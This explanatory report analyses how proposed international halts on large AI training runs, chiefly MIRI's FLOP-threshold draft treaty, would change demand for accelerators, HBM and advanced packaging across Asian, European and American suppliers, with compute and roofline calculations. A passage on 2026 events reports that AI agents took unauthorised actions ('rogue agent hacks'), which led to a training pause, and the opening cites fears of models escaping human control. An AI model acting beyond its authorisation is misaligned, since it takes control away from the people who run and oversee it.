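# Inference chips and what chip suppliers would sell under a halt on AI training

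## What would a training halt stop, and which chips does the question concern?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), though Google, Amazon and others also design their own. Companies buy accelerators to train new AI models and to run existing ones. Several groups of researchers have proposed an international halt on training models above a certain size, because they fear that much more capable models could escape human control. No such halt is in force. If one came, the owners of existing models would still need chips to run them, but they might buy fewer chips, or different ones. The companies affected by that change would be mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

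### Training, fine-tuning and inference

The model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training is the computation that sets the parameters from data. For a language model, the computer predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

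Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The parameters don't change, and each token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so about 45 billion such answers would take as much compute as the original training run. Inference uses a lot of compute in total only because there are so many requests.

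Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular use, usually with much less computation. A hospital that fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own discharge letters would use about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the computation in the original training run.

Reinforcement learning is a form of training that includes inference. The model writes many answers (the inference step), a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), an industry analysis of memory for AI chips, describes inference as a huge part of reinforcement learning. A halt on training would therefore also stop some inference.

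### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a detailed draft treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is written for a coalition led by the United States and China, and its limits are training thresholds measured in FLOP.

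Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand and hand over the code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the draft's term for any training after a model's first large run. The limit covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Without that last provision, a company could keep training its best existing model as before.

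These limits are low by industry standards. In a post explaining the choice of thresholds, MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, working at their full rated speed throughout, would take 730 days to complete that run, about ten weeks for 10²³ FLOP and about one week for 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 5 × 10²⁴, would both have been illegal to train. Neither was at the frontier even in 2025, when developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an estimate that MIRI's *Summary* of the draft repeats.

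The rules would hardly affect ordinary fine-tuning, however. The hospital above could train on 24 billion tokens, 240 times as many as it needs, before it had to report anything. The token allowance shrinks as models grow, since each token takes more FLOP, but most work to adapt models to a trade or a company's documents should fit well within it.

Running existing models would remain legal. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI, and their definition of a training run excludes inference because inference leaves the parameters unchanged. The coalition's technical body could also permit supervised training runs, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology. The draft has further rules on chip production, chip use and research, which could restrict what buyers can obtain, regardless of what they would prefer.

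The freedom to run models under a halt is conditional, which matters for any forecast of chip sales. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would also have to control inference if a model capable of catastrophic harm through inference already existed. In 2025 they judged that no such model existed yet. Negotiators who began today would face stronger models and might be less permissive. Whether inference continues freely therefore depends on when the halt begins as well as on its text.

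### Higher thresholds, conditional pauses and the position in late 2026

Other proposals would allow more training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023, whose thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing such a threshold does not always mean a ban. A treaty proposed by the researcher Tolga Bilge would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit training outright only above 2.5 × 10²⁵. That ceiling is 25 times MIRI's, and the laboratory would presumably need its own accelerators to train models up to that limit. Existing law is looser still. The European Union's AI Act classes models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, which imposes duties on the developer but does not prohibit training.

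Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks proved unacceptable. Under such a treaty, chip orders might continue unchanged for years and then stop at short notice. MIRI's draft is the more severe case for chip suppliers, because a conditional treaty that never led to a pause could barely affect their sales.

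Political interest grew during 2026, though mostly in measures milder than a halt. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework able to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, voluntarily paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in which its AI agents took unauthorised actions. It was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

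At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists among them a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, meant to slow the use of AI to improve itself. Anthropic had also moved the first large training run of its next model from November to January 2027. Delays of this length postpone training rather than cancel it, and a company that expects to resume within weeks has little reason to cancel chip orders. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on the same day as Amodei's proposals, calls instead for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can't be converted directly into a number of chips.

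Some people still advocate a real halt. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a research group, calls for AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China, and names MIRI's draft as one possible model for that deal. Amodei's essay, to which Lifland was responding, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A few days later, on 6 December, Amodei said that the American industry should not pause alone but could do so as part of a global move that included China. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), he rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but added that "we should try". 杨 reports that Britain hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach some agreement on AI safety. A binding cap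 on training compute remains a proposal, and any estimate of its cost to a supplier has to specify which cap is assumed.

### The parts of an accelerator and who makes them

The product that buyers call a chip is several pieces of silicon in a single package. The processor die does the arithmetic and holds a small amount of SRAM, a very fast memory that takes up a lot of area for the data it stores. Manufacturers describe the die by its process node, a generation of chip manufacturing such as 3-nanometre. Newer nodes fit more circuits into the same area and use less energy for the same work.

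Since SRAM cannot hold a large model, the parameters are stored beside the processor in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of eight or twelve thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked on a base die and connected vertically through the silicon. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which the processor can read at about 3 terabytes a second. Ordinary server DRAM is cheaper and denser but far slower to read. When Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025, all the leading accelerators for generative AI used HBM for both training and inference. A company that had to stop training could therefore keep running models on the chips it already had, but it is less clear whether it would buy the same kind again.

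A single stack of recent HBM needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, too many for a normal circuit board, so the manufacturer mounts the memory and the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. Engineers call this advanced packaging, and the best-known version is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. HBM and advanced packaging therefore tend to sell together. A buyer who switched to chips without HBM would often not need an interposer either, so the packaging lines in Taiwan would lose some sales along with the memory makers in South Korea.

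Links, or interconnect, carry data between accelerators. They compete with memory for space at the processor's edges, because HBM can occupy only two edges and the other two are needed for connections out of the package.

MIRI describes a narrow supply chain for the processor, in which Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. For the memory, Patel and colleagues report that the South Korean company Hanmi held a near monopoly in 2025 on the machines that bond HBM stacks together, and that Hanwha of South Korea and Besi of the Netherlands were trying to break it. SK Hynix fills the gaps in its stacks with a moulding material that it developed with Namics of Japan. The table adds some other well-known suppliers but is far from complete, especially for Japan, whose companies sell many of the machines and materials that chip factories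 use.

| Part | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | TSMC (manufacture) | Samsung (manufacture) | ASML (lithography machines) | Tokyo Electron (coating and etching machines) | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (design) |
| HBM | – | SK Hynix, Samsung (memory); Hanmi, Hanwha (bonding machines) | ASML (lithography machines); Besi (bonding machines) | Namics (moulding material); Disco (grinding machines) | Micron (memory) |
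| Package | TSMC (CoWoS) | – | Besi (die-placement machines) | Ibiden (substrates) | – |
| Links | TSMC (manufacture of switch chips) | – | – | – | Nvidia, Broadcom (design) |

The columns are based on where each company has its headquarters, which is not always where its factories are. Micron, for example, makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so a fall in its sales would reduce employment and tax revenue there as well.

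### Fewer chips or different chips

A halt could reduce a supplier's sales in two ways. Buyers might order fewer accelerators, which is the volume effect, or they might order accelerators that contain less of what the supplier makes, which is the mix effect. Let Q be the number of chips sold and c the supplier's average sales per chip, with 0 for the situation before the halt and 1 for the situation after it. Sales are Q × c, and the change in them is

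(Q₁ − Q₀)c₀ + Q₁(c₁ − c₀).

The first term, the volume effect, is the change in the number of chips multiplied by the old sales per chip. The second, the mix effect, is the change in sales per chip multiplied by the number of chips that buyers still order.

In an invented example, buyers order 100 chips before the halt, each with $3,000 of HBM, and the HBM maker sells $300,000 worth. After the halt they order 80 chips, half of them without HBM, so average HBM sales per chip fall to $1,500 and the total falls to $120,000. Of the $180,000 loss, $60,000 is the volume effect (20 fewer chips × $3,000) and $120,000 is the mix effect (80 chips × $1,500 less HBM per chip). Chip orders fall by a fifth but HBM sales fall by three-fifths, mostly because half the remaining chips use no HBM.

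The same 80 chips would affect other companies differently. A manufacturer that earned $1,000 on every processor die, with or without HBM, would lose $20,000, all from the drop in volume. SK Hynix and Samsung sell ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. If each of the 40 chips without HBM used $500 of ordinary DRAM from the same company, it would recover $20,000, shrinking its mix effect from −$120,000 to −$100,000.

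The split between the two effects depends partly on convention. Valuing the missing chips at the new sales per chip would give −$30,000 for volume and −$150,000 for mix, with the same total. c also depends on prices. If weak demand forced HBM makers to cut prices, the formula would record the cut under mix even though every chip still carried as much memory as before. In a forecast, the mix effect therefore measures a change in hardware only if prices are held constant.

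## How much chip demand would survive the halt?

The effect on the number of chips sold depends on how many accelerators do work that a halt would end, and on how quickly those accelerators would move to other work. Developers publish little about either, but recent estimates and a stock-market filing allow a rough calculation.

### Who uses AI chips, and for what

The research group Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of these chips were not yet installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take six.

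This stock tripled during 2025, so most of it is new. Epoch AI's Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The companies that train the most advanced models use less of the stock of AI chips than one might expect. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates cover research, training and inference together.

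| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million chips, which is 38% of the running stock if that stock was 16 million and 51% if it was 12 million. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run models whose parameters anyone can download, and makers of AI for images, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, also take a large share. Outside analysts thought these systems used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. A halt aimed at frontier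 models would still allow much of this work, though some of these users train large models too.

The five developers also serve customers, so a halt would put only part of their computing at risk. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, after using more for R&D in 2024.

Anthropic's figures are more recent and show a larger share going to research. The company filed to go public in October 2026, and the filing shows that computing and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most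 of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

If all five developers devote between half and two-thirds of their computing to R&D, they use 3.1 to 4.1 million H100-equivalents for it. That is 19% to 26% of running chips if there are 16 million, or 26% to 34% if there are 12 million. This estimate assumes that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI resemble the two companies with known figures, and it ignores training by everyone else. The share has probably risen since, because OpenAI's computing was growing about fourfold a year while the world's was tripling. A halt that ended all frontier research might therefore free around 30% of the world's AI chips.

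### Which research would stop

A halt might free far fewer chips than that, because most research computing doesn't go to the large training runs a threshold forbids. Before training a model for release, developers train many smaller ones to test ideas. They also use existing models to generate training data, and they train some models they never release.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of their research computing budgets three companies spent on the final training runs of released models. OpenAI spent an estimated 9.6% of its $5 billion budget on these runs in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent an estimated 12.3% of $216 million and 22.6% of $141 million, respectively. The Chinese budgets cover twelve-month periods ending in 2025 and come from documents that both companies published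 before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

The cost of the final runs is less certain than the budgets. Denain and Wu converted each model's estimated FLOP into dollars using assumptions about chip efficiency and rental prices. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share would be about 12%, but that is too low because the research budget still includes the experiments used to develop them. Final runs also keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the arithmetic is probably higher than their share of the spending, which is what these percentages measure.

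Applying these shares to the five frontier developers implies that their final training runs occupy only 2% to 6% of the world's running chips. Developers could free several times as many chips, but only by giving up the rest of their research.

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would directly stop the final training runs of new frontier models, any experiment above the limit, and most of the further training that developers now give their best models. Many smaller experiments would remain legal but lose their purpose. For example, developers often train a series of small models to predict how a large one will perform, and they would have no reason to do this if they couldn't train the large one. Nor would they need to generate synthetic data for a banned run.

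Some research would still be useful under a halt, such as work on safety or on making existing models cheaper to run. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12%. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the allocation to change if developers agreed to slow down, so these percentages are a poor guide to research under a halt.

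Other experiments might even become more valuable. If no one could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the way to a better model would be to get more out of each FLOP, and small experiments are how researchers learn to do that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the process:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

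A developer that cut its research computing by 90% but kept the same labour would still make about 35% as much progress, because 0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35. That would give developers a reason to keep some chips on research where the law allowed it. Tadepalli argues that regulation should also restrict research computing. A treaty that did so would free more chips than one that limited only individual training runs.

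If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, developers could still train and release large models, so most of their experiments would still be worth running. The halt would then free little more than the chips used for the largest runs.

### Reinforcement learning

All these figures depend on separating training from inference, but reinforcement learning mixes the two. The model writes its practice answers by ordinary inference, much as it would for a customer. Because so much of reinforcement learning is inference, Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve a smaller fraction of their rated speed in it than in other training.

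Chips freed from reinforcement learning could start serving customers fairly easily, since many of them already run a finished or nearly finished model. This overlap between training and inference also complicates a treaty. In a hypothetical reinforcement learning run, generating answers takes 80% of the FLOP and adjusting the parameters takes 20%. A treaty limit of 10²³ FLOP would cap the whole run at that amount if it counted both, but if it counted only the adjustments, the developer could use 5 × 10²³ FLOP in total and more chips would stay in research.

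### What small training runs could replace

Owners of idle accelerators could try to fill them with training runs below the threshold, but they would need an enormous number of runs. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a run takes 16 H100s two years at full rated speed, or 32 H100-years. One per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000 chips, which supply 200,000 H100-years in a year. Filling them would take

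200,000 ÷ 32 = 6,250 runs a year.

Real runs are slower. At 25% of rated speed, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume for most training, each run would take 128 H100-years. About 1,560 runs would then occupy 1% of the stock, and replacing 30% of the stock would still take almost 47,000 runs a year. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve 128 runs a day in writing.

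Ordinary fine-tuning would use even less chip capacity. The hospital that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on its discharge letters would need one H100 for about 45 hours at the same speed. One per cent of the world's stock of AI chips could do 39 million such jobs a year.

The result is very different with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each run would take 3,200 H100-years at full speed, so 63 runs would fill 1% of the stock. At the more realistic speed, about 16 runs would fill it, and the five frontier developers could reach that number with roughly three runs each. They would also run experiments beforehand. If final runs remained 10% to 23% of research computing, the experiments and final runs together would occupy about 4% to 10% of the stock.

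All these counts use the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected that stock to roughly triple again in 2026, and filling the same percentage would then take about three times as many runs.

### How soon inference would fill the freed chips

If small training runs can't use all the freed chips, inference might. Chip sales would then depend on how long owners could meet new inference demand with the chips they already had.

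Let x be the share of the stock that the halt frees, so that other work, treated here as inference, occupies the remaining 1 − x. If demand for inference grows by a factor G each year, it reaches (1 − x)Gᵀ after T years. The stock is full when this equals 1, which gives

T = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln G.

With x = 0.3 and G = 2.5, T is 0.357/0.916 = 0.39 years, or about five months. This value of G is the recent growth rate of chip sales, a stand-in for fast growth in inference. If demand grew by only 20% a year, the same chips would last about two years.

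| Share of stock freed (x) | G = 2.5 | G = 1.5 | G = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (roughly, final training runs only) | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 3 months |
| 20% | 3 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 30% (all frontier research) | 5 months | 11 months | 2 years |
| 50% | 9 months | 21 months | 3.8 years |

Growth also determines how many chips the owners would buy once their existing chips were fully used. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents, growth of 20% would require 4 million more in the following year, compared with about 13 million bought in 2025. At G = 2.5, the owners would need 30 million more. With 20% growth, chip makers would have two years of very low orders and then a market less than a third of its 2025 size.

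The formula leaves out retirements, which would shrink the stock and let demand fill it sooner. If owners scrapped 10% of their chips each year, the two years at G = 1.2 would fall to about 15 months. Retirements that high are unlikely at first, because two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

But orders already placed would lengthen both periods. At the end of 2025, at least 4 million H100-equivalents were on their way into data centres, on top of the 16 million running. If those chips also went to inference, the five months would become nearly eight and the two years just over three.

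Anthropic's contracts suggest how much more chip demand could be coming. The company has committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Some of its contracts last as long as 20 years, and one series of deals gives it access to as much as $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But Anthropic owes much of this money to cloud companies and data-centre landlords. A contract to rent computing in 2030 doesn't oblige anyone to order the chips today, so it protects a chip maker much less than a firm purchase order would.

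Chips also differ in how well they suit inference. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model uses software tools to carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips evidently do more of this work for the same arithmetic speed. If developers use their newest chips for research, 30% of the stock, measured in H100-equivalents, could have more than 30% of its inference capacity and take longer to fill with inference work.

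### Would use keep growing without better models?

The result therefore depends mostly on G, and there is no direct evidence of what G would be under a halt. Demand has grown very fast, but always while developers were releasing better models. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*).

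Revenue growth overstates the growth in computing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier, but Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. That spending includes research, so its growth doesn't measure the growth of inference either.

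Growth would probably continue for a while on frozen models. Computing was scarce in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter Anthropic paid for $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than in its long contracts. A company in that position could probably use some of the chips freed by the halt immediately, although its own research caused part of the shortage.

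Existing customers were also expanding their use very quickly. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which usually means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. A company that has given a model to one department can give it to the others without waiting for a better model. But the models improved during that year, and some customers may have spent more for that reason.

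Complaints from business customers are evidence both for and against strong chip demand during a halt. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the head of the company Mill, says some freely available models are as good as the expensive ones and calls the risk of customers switching "existential". If he is right, much of the demand doesn't depend on having the newest model. But customers who switch to save money often choose smaller models, which need fewer chips for the same number of answers.

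Price cuts could increase use further. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's fixed commitments would squeeze its profits if demand slowed. A developer that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them has a strong reason to sell answers cheaply. Low prices would bring existing chips into full use sooner, but leave developers with less money to buy new ones.

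Anthropic's slowdown in the same quarter is weaker evidence for a stall in demand than it looks. Its revenue grew by 47%, after 144% in the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects the slowdown to a period in which Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals', to customers' concerns about data retention, and possibly to the time of year. Customers who leave one developer for a better model elsewhere still use chips, and under a halt no rival could release a better large model to attract them.

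A better argument for a stall is that each kind of use has a limit. Epoch AI attributes the surge of 2026 particularly to coding and agentic tasks, which became large markets only when models were good enough at them. Frozen models could spread through those markets but would open fewer new ones. Engineers would also keep finding ways to run the same models with less computing, especially if they could no longer work on training. If use doubled each year while the computing per answer halved, G would be 1 and demand would never fill the freed chips.

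The largest cloud companies buy chips for the demand they expect in future. If a halt made them expect less, they might cut their orders even while inference was still growing. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and consumed most of these companies' operating profits.

Fast growth followed by a slowdown seems more likely than either extreme. If inference demand doubled in the first year, it would fill 30% of the stock in about six months, and chip orders would recover. If growth then dropped to 20% a year, orders would fall again, and could stay low for much longer than the first time. For a supplier, the number of chips now used for training may matter less than demand for the same models two or three years later.

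## What does running a model ask of a chip that training one does not?

Training keeps an accelerator's arithmetic circuits busy, but when it generates answers for users, most of those circuits can sit idle while it reads from memory. A company that no longer trained large models might therefore want a different balance of arithmetic, memory and links in the next chips it bought.

Most of the calculations below use Meta's Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters. It is small by current standards, but its design is public.

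### A training step

At the start of a training step, software divides a batch of text, often millions of tokens, among the chips. Each chip passes its tokens through the model's layers, multiplying the numbers that represent the tokens by large tables of parameters. This forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter per token, out of the six that training takes in total. The chip keeps the intermediate results, called activations, because it will use them again.

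In the backward pass, each chip works from the last layer to the first and calculates each parameter's gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. This takes the other four FLOP. The chips then combine their gradients, and a program called the optimiser adjusts the parameters.

During training, a chip reads the parameters, the activations and the optimiser's records from memory, but it uses each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens. In an example from *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, 128 GPUs train on 512 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 16,000 tokens per GPU. With so many tokens, the arithmetic takes much longer than the reading. The chips also send each other gradients and updated parameters, as well as partial results wherever several chips share a layer.

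### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, much like the forward pass of training. Each attention layer, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, also stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The chip compares each new token with the stored keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. Storing these keys and values in the KV cache saves the chip from processing the whole conversation again for each new token.

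In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time and can't start on a token until the previous one is finished. For each token, it reads the parameters and the conversation's KV cache, does about two FLOP per parameter, and adds one entry to the cache. If several chips share the model, they exchange partial results in every layer.

Large operators often run prefill and decode on separate machines. DeepSeek used roughly ten times as many GPUs for decode as for prefill when serving its V3 model, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), a paper on making decode more efficient.

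### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. A chip's balance point is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of programs below that intensity, and the chip's peak arithmetic rate limits those above it.

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure applies only when half the parameters are zeros in a regular pattern. The ordinary speed is half as high, about 990 trillion. The chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so its balance point is

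990 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 operations per byte.

Decoding for one user has a far lower arithmetic intensity than this. Each 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and takes two operations, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte, and the arithmetic circuits are busy roughly 1/295 of the time.

Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it needs at least two H100s. In decode, two H100s take 21 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token and only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so one user can get at most 48 tokens a second. In prefill, the chips use each parameter 4,000 times per reading for a 4,000-token prompt. The reading still takes 21 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes about 280. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed of decode but hardly speed up prefill.

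### Many users and the KV cache

Operators raise the intensity of decode by serving many requests together. The chip reads the parameters once per step and uses them for every request in the batch, so a batch of B requests does about B operations for each byte of parameters. At 295 requests, an H100 reaches its balance point for this part of the work. Storing the parameters in 8 bits while still calculating in 16 would halve the bytes read and lower the required batch to about 148 requests.

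Requests can't usually share a KV cache, however, because each has its own conversation. The size of one cache in bytes is

2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number,

where the 2 counts keys and values, and the KV heads are parallel sets of them. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads with 128 numbers each, which at 16 bits comes to about 328 kilobytes per token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,096 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 131,072.

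The next table uses these sizes to calculate how long eight H100s take to run one decode step, in which every request gains one token. Together, the chips have 640 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 26.8 terabytes a second. The calculation assumes full rated speed and no delay between chips.

| Requests × tokens in each | Arithmetic with parameters | Reading parameters | Reading KV caches | Tokens written per second, all requests |
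|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 4,096 | 0.02 ms | 5.2 ms | 0.05 ms | 190 |
| 295 × 4,096 | 5.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 14.8 ms | 14,800 |
| 11 × 131,072 | 0.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 17.6 ms | 480 |

With 295 short conversations, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters, but reading the caches takes almost three times as long as either. Adding requests doesn't reduce the cache-reading time per request, because each request has its own cache. With long conversations, only 11 requests fit in memory, and the eight chips write about a thirtieth as many tokens. Decode therefore needs enough memory capacity to hold a large batch and enough bandwidth to read it quickly.

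*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* gives similar estimates for newer models, based on real answers to 15 long-text tasks and assumed speeds for Nvidia's B200 accelerator. Reading the full-context caches would take 73% of decode time for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 86% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

### Newer accelerators

Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads 19.2 terabytes a second, according to its specification. It does 4,000 trillion ordinary 16-bit operations a second, so its balance point is 208 operations per byte, lower than the H100's. But its 8-bit arithmetic is more than four times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, and many operators now run models at 8 or even 4 bits.

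Each parameter still takes two operations at these lower precisions but occupies only one byte or half a byte. A chip running a batch of B requests therefore does 2B or 4B operations per byte of parameters. The table shows how many requests each chip needs to reach its balance point, leaving out the KV cache. The speeds for Google's two chips come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

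| Chip and precision | Balance point (operations per byte) | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 295 | 295 |
| H100, 8-bit | 591 | 295 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 208 | 208 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 911 | 456 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1,823 | 456 |
| Google TPU 8t (training), 4-bit | 1,930 | 483 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference), 4-bit | 1,174 | 294 |

Google's inference chip is slower at arithmetic than its training chip but has more memory, with 288 gigabytes of HBM against 216 and three times as much SRAM. It has about 66% more HBM per unit of arithmetic speed. Google's engineers explained at the Hot Chips conference that inference needs more HBM per unit of compute, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This suggests that demand for HBM would not necessarily fall if chips mostly ran models instead of training them.

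This is only one company's design, however. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists both chips as "coming soon", so customers have not yet shown how they would divide their orders between them. The same page also recommends the inference chip for reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the large share of inference in that kind of training.

A few months before Google announced the pair, two other Google researchers wrote in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) that no GPU or TPU had yet been designed solely for language-model inference. They added that inference versions were usually scaled-down training systems, which suit prefill but not decode. They argue that designers should concentrate on memory and on reducing communication delays between chips, because extra arithmetic capacity does little for decode.

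They argue in part that memory has fallen behind arithmetic. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold. AI rarely uses 64-bit numbers, though. Since then, from the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose 5.7-fold, more than 16-bit arithmetic speed (4-fold) but less than 8-bit (8.8-fold).

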